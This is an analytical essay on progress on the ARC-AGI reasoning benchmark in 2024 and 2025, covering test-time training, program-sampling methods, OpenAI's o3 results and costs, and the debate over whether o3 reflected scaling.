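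3. When a test puzzle arrives, the system makes practice puzzles out of it. It takes one demonstration pair, hides the output and asks the model to predict it from the remaining pairs. The correct answer is known, so the model can train on it.
4. It makes many more practice puzzles by swapping colours, rotating or flipping the grids and changing the order of the pairs. If it turned the falling-cells puzzle on its side, for example, the red cells would slide sideways in every grid, and there would still be one consistent rule to learn.
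5. The model trains briefly on these practice puzzles, which adjusts all its weights to this one task.
6. It then answers several rotated and flipped versions of the real test input. The system turns the answers back and picks the most common one. This works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while the right ones agree.

Cole and Osman measured how much the last steps contributed on the private tasks, using two hours on the contest's old graphics processor. They trained the small and large models on only about a tenth as much data as the base model, because they could not afford more.

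| Model | Share of training data | Single answer | With voting | With test-time training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Base | 100% | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large | 10% | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Patel had given the system's score as about 35%, and Chollet had said it would be only 1% or 2% without test-time training. The 5% here presumably comes from a better-trained version. The higher figure doesn't change Chollet's point, since the base model tripled its score when it could train on the puzzle it was trying to solve.

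His complaint was that a five-year-old does well on ARC without practising on millions of similar puzzles. There is a partial answer in the table. The base model solved only 5% of the tasks without training on the test puzzle, and it should have done well if the system had merely stored the solutions. But the practice was clearly important. Cole and Osman say they could not have reached their best scores without it, and the base model overtook the large one only when test-time training was added. They think practice teaches the model useful habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a rule against every example. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the benefit came from such habits and how much from having seen similar rules before.

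Chollet placed Cole's model and the 2020 winner at opposite ends of a spectrum. The winner built long chains of operations from a small library, while Cole's model has millions of learned pieces but, according to Chollet, combines them only in simple ways.

### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had the model try many times without changing its weights. Patel described an early attempt in the June interview. His friends Ryan and Buck, evidently Greenblatt and a colleague, had prompted Claude Opus the night before and reported a score of 25% on the public tasks. They showed it other ARC puzzles with the reasoning explained and had it write Python code.

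Later that month Greenblatt published *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, where "SoTA" means state of the art. GPT-4o wrote thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle. Greenblatt's software ran them on the demonstration inputs to find those that produced the right outputs. GPT-4o also revised some of the failed programs. The successful programs supplied the answers for the test input.

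His method scored 50% on the public tasks, but the 34% record was set on the harder private tasks, where the contest rules did not allow GPT-4o. It is therefore difficult to say whether his method was the state of the art.

Sampling helps so much because the demonstrations make it easy to reject bad programs. If GPT-4o wrote a correct program once in a thousand tries, 2,048 tries would produce at least one correct program about 87% of the time. Some bad programs can still pass the demonstrations, however. In the falling-cells puzzle, a program that let falling red cells overlap would pass both demonstrations and still get the test wrong.

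Greenblatt also measured how accuracy grew with the number of programs. ARC Prize reports that each doubling added roughly the same number of points, and credits him with 43% at 2,048 programs per puzzle, though it doesn't name the puzzle set. The organisers thought that reaching 85% would take 100 million programs per puzzle, which works out at a little under three points per doubling. This supports the weak scaling claim, because more computation kept producing better results, but the number of programs needed soon becomes impractically large.

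Chollet had been unconcerned about the early attempt in June, but his organisation was more critical of Greenblatt's curve in September. It replied that any brute-force search improves in this way, and that people solve the puzzles by considering a few ideas rather than thousands.

The point about people is fair, but the comparison with brute force is less convincing. A blind search through Python programs would find almost no correct ones in 2,048 tries. GPT-4o made good guesses, which is what Chollet wanted the neural network in his hybrid to do.

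The curve also assumes that the model and the search method stay the same, but by December Jeremy Berman, a start-up co-founder, had improved on both. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that his system scored 53.6% on the semi-private tasks. He used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14% on its own, to write a batch of programs. His software tested them on the demonstrations and used the best ones as the starting point for the next batch. He kept some variety among them so that the search would not settle too early on one wrong idea. Berman used at most 500 programs per puzzle, about a quarter of what Greenblatt used for his 43%. The better model and search evidently raised the score more than doubling the number of programs several more times would have.

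### The 2024 contest and test-time training

The contest ended on 10 November with 1,430 teams entered. None reached the 85% needed for the grand prize. ARC Prize gives MindsAI the highest score on the private tasks, 55.5%, but the team did not publish its code and so could not win. The $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%, and the next two entries both scored 40%. Cole and Osman claim 58% for their system, without explaining the difference from the official figure.

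The ARChitects and MindsAI both used test-time training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful study of the technique from that autumn. Like Cole's method, the paper's method makes practice puzzles from the demonstrations and chooses the final answer by vote, but it leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights from scratch for each puzzle.

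They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on generated puzzles and tested it on 80 public tasks. Then they removed or changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Tasks solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No training on the outputs of the remaining demonstrations | 26 |
| One set of additional weights shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on separate input-output pairs, not on practice puzzles | 18 |
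| No rotated, flipped or recoloured copies | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

The paper gives the overall improvement as 5% to 29%. These figures are presumably numbers of tasks, not percentages, because the paper also describes a loss of 11 tasks as a 38% drop, and 11 is 38% of 29. In that case the score rose from about 6% to 36%, though the improvement is nearly sixfold either way.

The rotated and recoloured copies mattered most, and they relied on human knowledge that an ARC rule usually still holds when the grid is rotated. The training format also mattered. A model trained on isolated pairs did much worse than one that practised inferring a rule from several examples, which suggests that the model needed to get better at inferring this kind of rule, not just at reproducing the demonstrations.

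Test-time training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on the full set of 400 public evaluation tasks from 18.3% to 47.1%. With a model from the Cornell group that had generated 400,000 practice puzzles, the method reached 53.0%. When Akyürek and colleagues also added the Cornell group's program-writing system, the score rose to 61.9%, or 62.8% according to the paper's table.

Humans averaged 60.2% on the same evaluation tasks, well below the human level implied by the organisers' 85% prize threshold. Melanie Mitchell explains in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the usual human estimate comes from a study in which crowd workers averaged about 84% on 40 of the easier training tasks.

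The joint entry scored only 47.5% on the semi-private tasks. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that these tasks differ more from their training tasks than the public tasks do. They also admit that they tuned their settings on 80 of the public tasks, and that the underlying model's training data might have included the public set. Any of these would inflate the public score, so 47.5% better indicates how well the system could solve unfamiliar puzzles.

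One of their results is what one would expect if Chollet is right that test-time training is a form of program synthesis. Cornell's group had found that its program-writing model and its grid-drawing model solved largely different puzzles. The grid-drawing model solved only 42.2% of the puzzles that the program-writing model could solve. With the new test-time training, this share rose to 73.5%. Even so, the two models may solve the same puzzles in different ways.

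The private tasks were also closer to being fully solved than any single score suggests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a large pool of the contest's entries could score 81% combined. The comparable figure for 2020 was 49%. Even allowing for lucky answers, most of the private tasks were within reach of at least one program running on an old graphics processor.

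### Small models that adapt and large ones that do not

GPT-4o solved 5% of the semi-private tasks, while the best models small enough to run on the contest's hardware solved more than half of the private ones. This counts against the strong scaling claim, because if size were what mattered for learning a new rule, GPT-4o should not have scored so far below them.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the small models had been trained on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles and GPT-4o was a general-purpose product. But Cole's base model had that training too, and when it answered directly it still scored 5%, the same as GPT-4o on a different hidden set. Training on similar puzzles had made up for a very large difference in size, and most of the remaining improvement came from training on the test puzzle itself.

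Model size still helped. Cole's large model beat his small one at every stage after the same amount of practice, and the small model with test-time training (12%) did worse than the large one with voting alone (18%). Akyürek and colleagues found that bigger models did better before test-time training, although their one-billion and three-billion-parameter models scored equally well after it. Nobody had published the obvious experiment of giving a model as large as GPT-4o the same practice and letting it train on each puzzle. People who believed in the weak scaling claim could reasonably expect such a model to do better still.

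A later result suggests that model size matters even less on this benchmark. ARC Prize reports that a network with seven million parameters scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025, with all the important task-specific training done at test time.

ARC Prize was surprised that scores on its leaderboard for commercial models had risen at about the same pace as those in the main contest, although leaderboard entrants could use the largest models and a thousand times as much computation. The organisers might take this as a sign that scale was of little use, but Berman's entry had raised an off-the-shelf model's score from 14% to 53.6% without changing the model's weights. Patel's friends had said that adding the missing ability to a language model would be fairly straightforward, and for ARC puzzles they seemed closer to being right than Chollet.

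It was less clear that these additions would work elsewhere. Greenblatt and Berman relied on demonstrations that could expose a bad program, and the test-time trainers relied on rotations and colour swaps. Few problems outside ARC allow either approach. Akyürek and colleagues also tried test-time training, without rotations, on the 27 mostly verbal tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The average score rose from 50.5% to 57.8%, a useful gain but much smaller than the one on ARC, and the score on true-or-false logic expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The o1 models were a better test of whether a language model could adapt in general, because they needed no tools made for grids. In September, o1-preview had solved 18 of the 100 semi-private tasks.

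## What o3 scored in December 2024 and how Chollet explained it

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a new reasoning model that had scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much computation. The previous record on those tasks was Jeremy Berman's 53.6%. In June, Chollet had been sceptical that a language model would reach 80% within a year, but o3 passed that mark six months later.

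ARC Prize ran the test and presented the results in a live broadcast with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In a post the same day, Chollet called the result a breakthrough, explained how he thought o3 worked, and said it was not AGI.

### Six samples or 1,024

OpenAI chose the two settings, in which o3 worked through each task either 6 or 1,024 times. ARC Prize calls each run a sample. It also published the total number of tokens used. On the semi-private tasks at the lower setting, o3 used 33.5 million tokens over 600 samples, or about 56,000 tokens per sample.

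| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | about 56,000 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | about 56,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | about 46,000 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | about 23,000 |

On the semi-private tasks, the samples were equally long in both settings, so the extra computation evidently went into more attempts rather than longer ones. But on the public tasks, the average length halved at the higher setting. If those samples were still about 46,000 tokens long, 9.5 billion tokens would cover only about 513 of them per task. Perhaps o3 made half the stated number of attempts on the public tasks, but ARC Prize doesn't explain the discrepancy.

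The rules allow two answers per test input, so the system had to choose among 1,024 answers. Mitchell (2024), in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, believed that o3 got the same prompt each time and that the system chose the most frequent answer, much as Jack Cole's system did. OpenAI had said very little about the method, so this was partly a guess.

If she was right, more samples could raise the score without any single sample getting better. Suppose o3 solves a puzzle in 15% of its samples, and its most common wrong answer appears in 8%. With six samples, there is a 38% chance that none is right. With 1,024, about 154 are right and about 82 give that wrong answer, so the right answer is almost always the most common one. But if o3 gives a wrong answer more often than the right one, extra samples make the mistake more likely.

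A contributor to *o3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that this would mean any one chain of thought was probably wrong on the puzzles that o3 solved only at the higher setting. Those puzzles account for about 12 points of the 87.5%. o3 reached the other 75.7% with only six samples per puzzle, whereas Ryan Greenblatt had needed GPT-4o to write thousands of programs per puzzle to reach 50% on easier tasks. But each of o3's samples was far longer than one of those programs.

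Gaining the extra 12 points required doubling the computation more than seven times, so o3 gained about 1.6 points per doubling. Greenblatt's method had gained just under three points per doubling. The lower rate doesn't show that o3's search was worse, because o3 started much closer to 100% and its remaining puzzles were presumably the hardest.

The semi-private set has only 100 tasks, so the margin of error on o3's 75.7% is about eight points either way, which is too small to explain its lead over Berman's program.

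### What the test cost

Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford University, calculated that at the higher setting o3 wrote about 137 pages per sample and 43 million words per task, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He added that his ten-year-old could solve one of these puzzles in about four minutes.

The dollar cost is much harder to determine because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 in December 2024. ARC Prize had to estimate one, and has since changed its estimate twice. For the first two estimates below, the prices per million tokens are the published costs divided by the token counts.

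| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025, using the price of o1-pro | about $600 | $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025, using the price of o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

At first ARC Prize withheld the cost of the higher setting, though it showed a rough figure on a chart. It reported that running the lower setting on the 400 public tasks cost $6,677. According to Ord, the organisers raised their estimate in March because they noticed that OpenAI was charging ten times as much for o1-pro, an inferior model. Sherwood News reported that the new cost might be as high as $30,000 per puzzle, and that the 87.5% score was no longer on the leaderboard chart, which showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

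ARC Prize had put the lower score, 75.7%, in first place on its public leaderboard because the test cost less than $10,000. At the March price of $200 per task, the 100 semi-private tasks would have cost about $20,000, above that limit. At o3-pro's price, the estimate fell to $2,680.

Ord drew a stronger conclusion from the March price than it supported. In December, o3 had seemed to give much better results for the money than o1. On the revised chart, o3 was barely above the o1 trend, and Ord was less impressed. But o3 itself had not changed, and ARC Prize later withdrew most of the price increase. His other reason for doubt, that o3 had trained on ARC tasks and o1 had not, did not depend on the price.

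Even the current table is inconsistent. Three of its four rows use $80 per million tokens, but the cost for six samples on the public tasks is still $66,772, which fits the March price. At $80, it would be about $8,900. The table therefore makes a public task look six times as expensive as a semi-private one, although o3 used fewer tokens on it. Token counts are safer because they don't depend on prices, but they don't measure computation exactly, since a token from a large model takes more computation to produce than one from a small model.

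Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) had already questioned the comparison with o1 in January, because nobody had tested the two models at the same cost. Even at its lower setting, o3 used more than ten times as much computation as the cheapest version of o1. The article noted that o3's higher setting cost about a thousand times as much as paying an untrained person, and estimated from past trends that closing this gap would take about five years.

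Most of the cost gap between o3 and people, whom Chollet had paid about $5 per task, closed in one year. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, quotes ARC Prize's announcement that GPT-5.2 Pro, a later OpenAI model, had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, which the organisers called a 390-fold improvement in efficiency. The multiple depends on which price one uses for o3, but it would be nearly 300 even with the first estimate. Chollet had correctly predicted in his post that the cost of such systems would fall quickly, and o3's high price turned out to be a poor reason for dismissing its result.

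### Training on the public tasks

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set (300 of the 400 tasks), so Chollet's post labelled the model "tuned". He acknowledged that ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so he didn't know how much it had helped.

The rules he had given Patel allowed this, since they excluded only the mass production of similar puzzles. OpenAI did not say whether it had also generated its own puzzles. Mitchell saw no sign that it had, but she wasn't certain.

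ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (April 2025) describes the training material as 75% of the "ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that would have to include some of the evaluation tasks, which would make the scores much less meaningful. The wording is probably loose, because the December statement specified the training set and Mitchell also gives the figure as 300 of 400 tasks.

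People disagreed about what "tuned" meant. Contributors to the *o3* discussion tried to infer it from remarks by OpenAI staff, who seemed to deny any separate fine-tuning for ARC. The 300 tasks might have been a small part of o3's general training, or OpenAI might have used them for reinforcement learning. The original poster first wrote that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on them, then retracted the claim and later admitted to being confused.

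One contributor also noted that OpenAI could have seen the semi-private tasks when ARC Prize tested its earlier models on them, but had no evidence that the company had kept or trained on them. The same risk applied to every company whose models ARC Prize had tested more than once.

### Why o3 did not win the grand prize

The prize, by then $600,000, required a score of at least 85% on the private tasks, which o3 never attempted. The model was ineligible because entries had to run offline and have open code, while o3 ran only on OpenAI's machines and the company kept its workings secret. The 2024 contest had also closed in November.

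Even without those obstacles, o3 scored below 85% on its lower setting, and its higher setting used far more computation than the contest allowed. ARC Prize said it would keep running the contest until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution that reached 85%.

### Chollet's explanation

Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and a qualitative change from earlier language models. He said it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered and was arguably close to human level on ARC. Despite the cost, he did not think the result was simply brute force, and he told readers they would have to update all their intuitions about what AI could do. In June, he had said that scaling did not make language models any more intelligent.

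Chollet explained the breakthrough with the theory he had given Patel and Carroll. According to this theory, language models stored many programs but could not combine them into a new one when a task needed it. He said that the o series "fixes that". He also took the result as proof that training bigger versions of the same architecture had not been enough, though that conclusion depends on what counts as scaling.

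Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, perhaps in a similar way to AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero searches ahead through the moves that its neural network rates as promising and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. In o3, the steps would be pieces of written reasoning, and a second model would presumably evaluate which lines were worth continuing. Chollet called each chain of thought a program in natural language, so this would be a form of the program search he had been recommending.

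But he saw two important differences from the hybrid he had in mind. A computer can check a Python program for the falling-cells puzzle by running it on both demonstrations, whereas a language model has to carry out an instruction like "red cells fall until something stops them" and, according to Chollet, another model has to judge whether it worked. He expected this judgement to be less reliable on unfamiliar problems. The difference may be smaller on ARC than he suggested, because a model can apply its rule to a demonstration and compare the resulting grid with the correct one.

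The other difference was that AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, while Chollet believed o3 relied on examples of reasoning that human experts had written and labelled. This was speculation, like the rest of his account of the mechanism. *o3* quotes a statement from the launch that the model was "powered by further scaling up RL [reinforcement learning] beyond o1". That suggests o3 learned a good deal from its own attempts, though it doesn't rule out that o3 also learned from human examples.

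Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the comparison with tree search was wrong. Mitchell quotes his view that o1 and o3 might be just one language model producing text in the ordinary way. Lambert was also speculating, and Mitchell did not know whether he or Chollet was right.

The token counts slightly support Lambert's view. Chollet said that a single task could take tens of millions of tokens because the search had to explore so many paths. But 57 million tokens per task is 1,024 samples of 56,000 tokens each. If those samples were independent attempts followed by a vote, any search took place within each sample rather than across all 57 million tokens, perhaps as a person tries an idea on paper, crosses it out and tries another. One could still call this program search, but it would not need a tree or a separate judge.

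### Why Chollet said it was not AGI

Chollet gave two reasons for thinking o3 was not AGI. The first was that it still failed some very easy tasks. Even with 1,024 samples, it missed about 34 of the 400 public tasks. One task it failed requires drawing lines between single blue squares and coloring blue any rectangle that a line crosses. ARC Prize published examples of the failures and asked the public to help find what they had in common.

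Chollet also expected o3 to do badly on ARC-AGI-2, due early the next year. Preliminary data suggested o3 might score under 30% even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. He added that AGI would have arrived when nobody could create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The released version of o3 later scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its low and medium settings. This fits his forecast but doesn't properly test it, because the released model was different and used less computation.

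Chollet wrote that ARC had never been an acid test for AGI and that his organisation had said so dozens of times that year. He had told Patel in June that a solution would be a milestone but not necessarily AGI. But Mitchell observed that the name ARC-AGI gives the impression that solving the puzzles amounts to general intelligence. The organisers had chosen that name only a few months earlier.

In March 2025, while launching a harder test that o3 could not solve, ARC Prize (2025) described o3 and similar systems as having gone from "zero to one" in fluid intelligence. So the organisers still thought the December result showed some real ability to adapt, but they added that such systems were very inefficient and needed a lot of human supervision in training to adapt to new fields.

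### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize now calls the December model o3-preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture, and that OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, even the public training ones. It could also process images, had less computation available for each answer, and was trained further for chat and other products.

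ARC Prize tested the released model on the same 100 semi-private tasks.

| Model and setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% |
| Released o3, low | 41% |
| Released o3, medium | 53% |

At the medium setting, the model returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and the organisers counted the other seven as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored only about 60%. At the high setting, it answered fewer than half of the tasks. Its earlier answers were more accurate than its later ones, and it had also done worse on the missing tasks at lower settings, so the organisers warned against reporting a score.

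ARC Prize had checked the December scores, and the retest does not show that they were wrong, because it tested a different model. But the public could not use the December model, and outsiders could not repeat the test. People who took 75.7% or 87.5% as the score of the o3 that OpenAI sold overestimated it by a wide margin.

The lower scores don't show how much o3-preview had gained from training on ARC, because OpenAI also changed the model's size, architecture, computation and other training, any of which could have lowered the score. The right comparison, which Chollet's post had mentioned, was to test a version of the December model that hadn't been trained on the 300 tasks.

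The 53% is still useful evidence that the improvement did not come only from practising on ARC. According to ARC Prize, models that write a single ordinary chain of thought usually reached no more than about 30%, and GPT-4o had scored 5%. The organisers doubted that bigger base models or standard chain-of-thought methods could explain o3's lead, but they didn't know what OpenAI had done differently. They also thought the released model had probably been trained on some ARC material from the internet, so 53% may be slightly higher than it would score on unfamiliar puzzles.

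## Whether o3 was an instance of the scaling Chollet had doubted

Chollet thought o3 proved him right about scaling. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote in his December post for ARC Prize. He used "scaling" to mean training bigger versions of the same architecture on more data, as companies had done from 2019 to 2023. But OpenAI's researchers presented o3 as a language model they had improved by scaling up its training. The disagreement is partly about how OpenAI made o3 and partly about what counts as scaling.

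### What OpenAI has said about o3

When o3 launched, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote that further scaling of reinforcement learning powered it. He also wrote that o1 was "just an LLM trained with RL". VentureBeat quoted both remarks that month in an article that Kowatek reposted as *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

Developers had already trained language models with one kind of reinforcement learning, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a chatbot's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. McAleese meant a kind closer to the training of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that improved at Go by playing many simulated games with the clear goal of winning. A mathematics problem with a known answer gives a language model an equally clear goal. The model writes out many attempts,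 a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, McAleese attributed o3's lead over o1 to the larger scale of this training.

OpenAI gave more detail in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares a system whose search people had designed with one that had to find its own methods. The company entered a version of o1, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. Engineers had designed software that grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups with the help of a learned scoring function, and submitted up to 50 per problem. The system earned 213 points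 out of 600, compared with an average of 156 for 50 programs picked at random.

OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems without that procedure. It took 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. With this crude rule, o3 scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. In its chains of thought, o3 did some of the checking that engineers had previously designed. Before submitting a fast program for a hard problem, it sometimes wrote a slow one that was simple enough to trust and compared their outputs. OpenAI concluded that such strategies "emerged naturally from end-to-end RL".

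This is the best public evidence about how o3 works, but it comes from OpenAI, which sells the model. It also concerns early versions of o3 on programming problems, and OpenAI has not published a comparable account of the ARC test. In the programming work, o3 could run its code and see the results, and we don't know whether it could do so on the ARC puzzles.

### Chollet's guess about a separate evaluator

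Chollet had some reason to guess that a second model guided o3's search through chains of thought. OpenAI's o1-ioi had a roughly similar evaluator, a scoring function, though it judged finished programs. But OpenAI dropped that function for o3 and has not confirmed that o3 used any such evaluator on ARC.

Other researchers doubted the guess from the start. On the day of the announcement, Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind called the combination of search and current reinforcement learning a "dead end". In a remark that Kowatek also reproduces, he said the beauty of language models' reasoning was that they generate it autoregressively, with each token depending on the ones before, and without searching over possible continuations. Zhou worked for a competitor and was talking about language models in general, so his remarks are evidence of what experts thought possible, not of what OpenAI had done.

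Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that there was no evidence beyond hearsay that OpenAI had added tree search to o3. o3 had come out only about three months after o1, so he thought the simplest explanation was that OpenAI had scaled up the same architecture and training method.

ARC Prize gradually moved towards this view without quite adopting it. A table in *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) lists o1 as using no search and o3-preview as using "search + sampling", although the text admits that this is speculation. In March, ARC Prize (2025) still labelled o3-preview as "CoT + Search/Synthesis" (CoT is chain of thought). By June, *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reported that OpenAI had told ARC Prize to set the number of samples separately from the reasoning effort, which ARC Prize thought was a second way of adding computation. It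 also described how a model can notice that it is stuck and change course within one long chain of thought. It still classed o3 as a mixture of deep learning and program synthesis, but put it closer to deep learning.

An evaluator might still have helped choose among o3's 1,024 answers or judged its reasoning during training, since McAleese's description rules out neither. But there is no good evidence that o3 used a tree search, and its programming results show that a model can learn to check and revise its work without one.

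Chollet had also guessed that o3 depended on reasoning that human experts had written and labelled. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models that made such data look less necessary. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its pre-trained model V3 by reinforcement learning alone, and added human examples of reasoning for R1. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 scored 15.8%, a difference of about two tasks. ARC Prize concluded that human labels were unnecessary where a computer could check the answers, and expected that a scaled-up R1-Zero could beat ARC-AGI-1 without them. Both models scored far below o3, so their results don't show how OpenAI trained it.

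### The argument that o3 needed a new idea

Chollet's argument that o3 was not the scaling he had doubted does not depend on o3 using tree search. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting existing text, whereas the training of o1 and o3 rewarded them for reaching correct answers by whatever reasoning worked. Scaling up pre-training does not add that second kind of reward. In September 2024, ARC Prize noted that OpenAI said it had developed a new reinforcement-learning algorithm for o1. The organisers had asked for new architectures or algorithms that let systems learn at test time, and a new algorithm that taught a model to work through unfamiliar puzzles is at least close to that.

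The earlier scores also support Chollet's view. After four years of larger models, GPT-4o still did worse than blind search, although its training data covered far more than any ARC puzzle requires. It was hard to identify any knowledge it lacked, so Chollet's explanation that it could not recombine what it had learned was reasonable. OpenAI then trained o3 to reason at length, and it did much better.

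In June 2025, ARC Prize wrote that o3-preview had "marked the end of AGI scaling exclusively through pre-training". They complained that the industry had led the public to believe this would never happen. They noted that even Anthropic, which they described as a strong supporter of pre-training, had adopted chain-of-thought methods.

Chollet's claim that o3 proved "architecture is everything" is the weakest part of the argument. If McAleese and Lambert are right, o3's network could have the same design as an ordinary language model's, and only the training and the amount of text it wrote before answering changed. Chollet may have meant the architecture of the whole system. Even so, ARC Prize's statement in March that o3-preview combined language models with "reasoning synthesis engines" made o3 sound like two separate systems joined together, and nothing OpenAI has published supports that.

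### The argument that o3 was scaling

OpenAI described its work on o3 as "scaling". When it released the model in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) said reinforcement learning had shown the same "more compute = better performance" trend as the pre-training of its GPT models. The company had "retrac[ed] the scaling path", this time with reinforcement learning, using ten times as much computation for both training and reasoning, and performance was still improving.

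Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, makes the same case in more general terms in his lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026). He attributes AI's progress since 2019 mainly to scaling data and computation. He presents reasoning models as "a new dimension for scaling", because developers had spent more and more on training while an ordinary ChatGPT answer still cost less than a cent.

People who believed in scaling can also say that they had planned this step. Months before o1, Patel's friends had told him to expect reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning. On the day OpenAI announced o3, Anthropic released a video in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled why he and his colleagues had scaled up language models. Interconnects quotes him as saying that the models "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of them". By this account, pre-training was meant to produce a model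 good enough for reinforcement learning to improve. Amodei was speaking years after the decision, and RLHF is not the training that OpenAI used for reasoning, but his remark makes o3 look less like a change of direction.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had predicted that AI would combine the strengths of systems like AlphaGo with those of large language models. Chollet cited him in the December post as having anticipated the search he thought o3 performed. But AlphaGo both learned by reinforcement and searched through future moves. McAleese compared o3 with AlphaGo's reinforcement learning, while Chollet compared it with AlphaGo's search. McAleese's comparison fits the available evidence better.

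The organisers had also complicated their own position in September 2024, when ARC Prize wrote that o1 was "not a departure from the broader paradigm" of fitting a curve to data, and that AGI still needed new ideas. If o3 was o1 with more training, then either o1 already contained the new idea or o3 succeeded without one. Chollet implied the first in his December post by crediting the whole o series with fixing the main limitation of language models.

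### From GPT-4o to o1, and from o1 to o3

OpenAI added a new training method between GPT-4o and o1, and says it mostly used more of that method between o1 and o3. Scores on the semi-private tasks rose a lot both times.

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | What OpenAI had changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | |
| o1, high effort | 35% | Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought |
| Released o3, high effort | 60.8% | About ten times as much computation in training and reasoning |

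The figure for o1 is from ARC Prize's January table and is slightly higher than the 32% Mike Knoop gave in December. In April, the released o3 failed to return most of its answers at high effort, but ARC Prize reported a complete score by June. The released o3 is better for the comparison than o3-preview because OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks.

The new method therefore added about 30 points, and scaling it up added about 26 more. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports a similar pattern in programming. On the contest site Codeforces, GPT-4o does better than 11% of human competitors, o1 better than 89%, and o3 better than 99.8%. The gain in Codeforces rating was larger from o1 to o3 (1,051 points) than from GPT-4o to o1 (865 points).

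These figures are reliable only if OpenAI accurately described what it changed. Lambert suspected that o3 also had a larger base model, perhaps two to five times the size of the previous one, because it cost so much more to run. Part of the extra cost came from longer answers, so the cost is weak evidence of a larger base model. But if the base model was larger, pre-training also contributed to the second step.

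o3-preview's 75.7% is harder to break down. It wrote about 335,000 tokens per task across its six samples, while o1 at high effort wrote 22,000. Between medium and high effort, o1 had gained four points as its average rose from 13,000 tokens to 22,000. If it had kept gaining at that rate, it would have reached about 56% with o3-preview's token budget, which is half of the way from 35% to 75.7%. That is probably generous to o1, since ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models think for longer. Training on 300 ARC tasks may have helped as well. Whatever the explanation, later models did not match the result quickly. The Decoder reported that o3-preview still led on ARC-AGI-1 by a wide margin when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

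### Would more compute for GPT-4 have been enough?

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a test of Chollet's counterfactual. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model so far, built mainly by scaling up pre-training. It did not write a long chain of thought before answering. The table compares it with other models from the first half of 2025, using scores from ARC Prize's March and June posts.

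| Model | Trained to reason at length | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | No | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Grok 3 | No | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 15.8% | 0.3% in March, 1.3% in June |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | Yes | 16.5% | 0.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 35% | 0.0% |
| Released o3, high effort | Yes | 60.8% | 6.5% |

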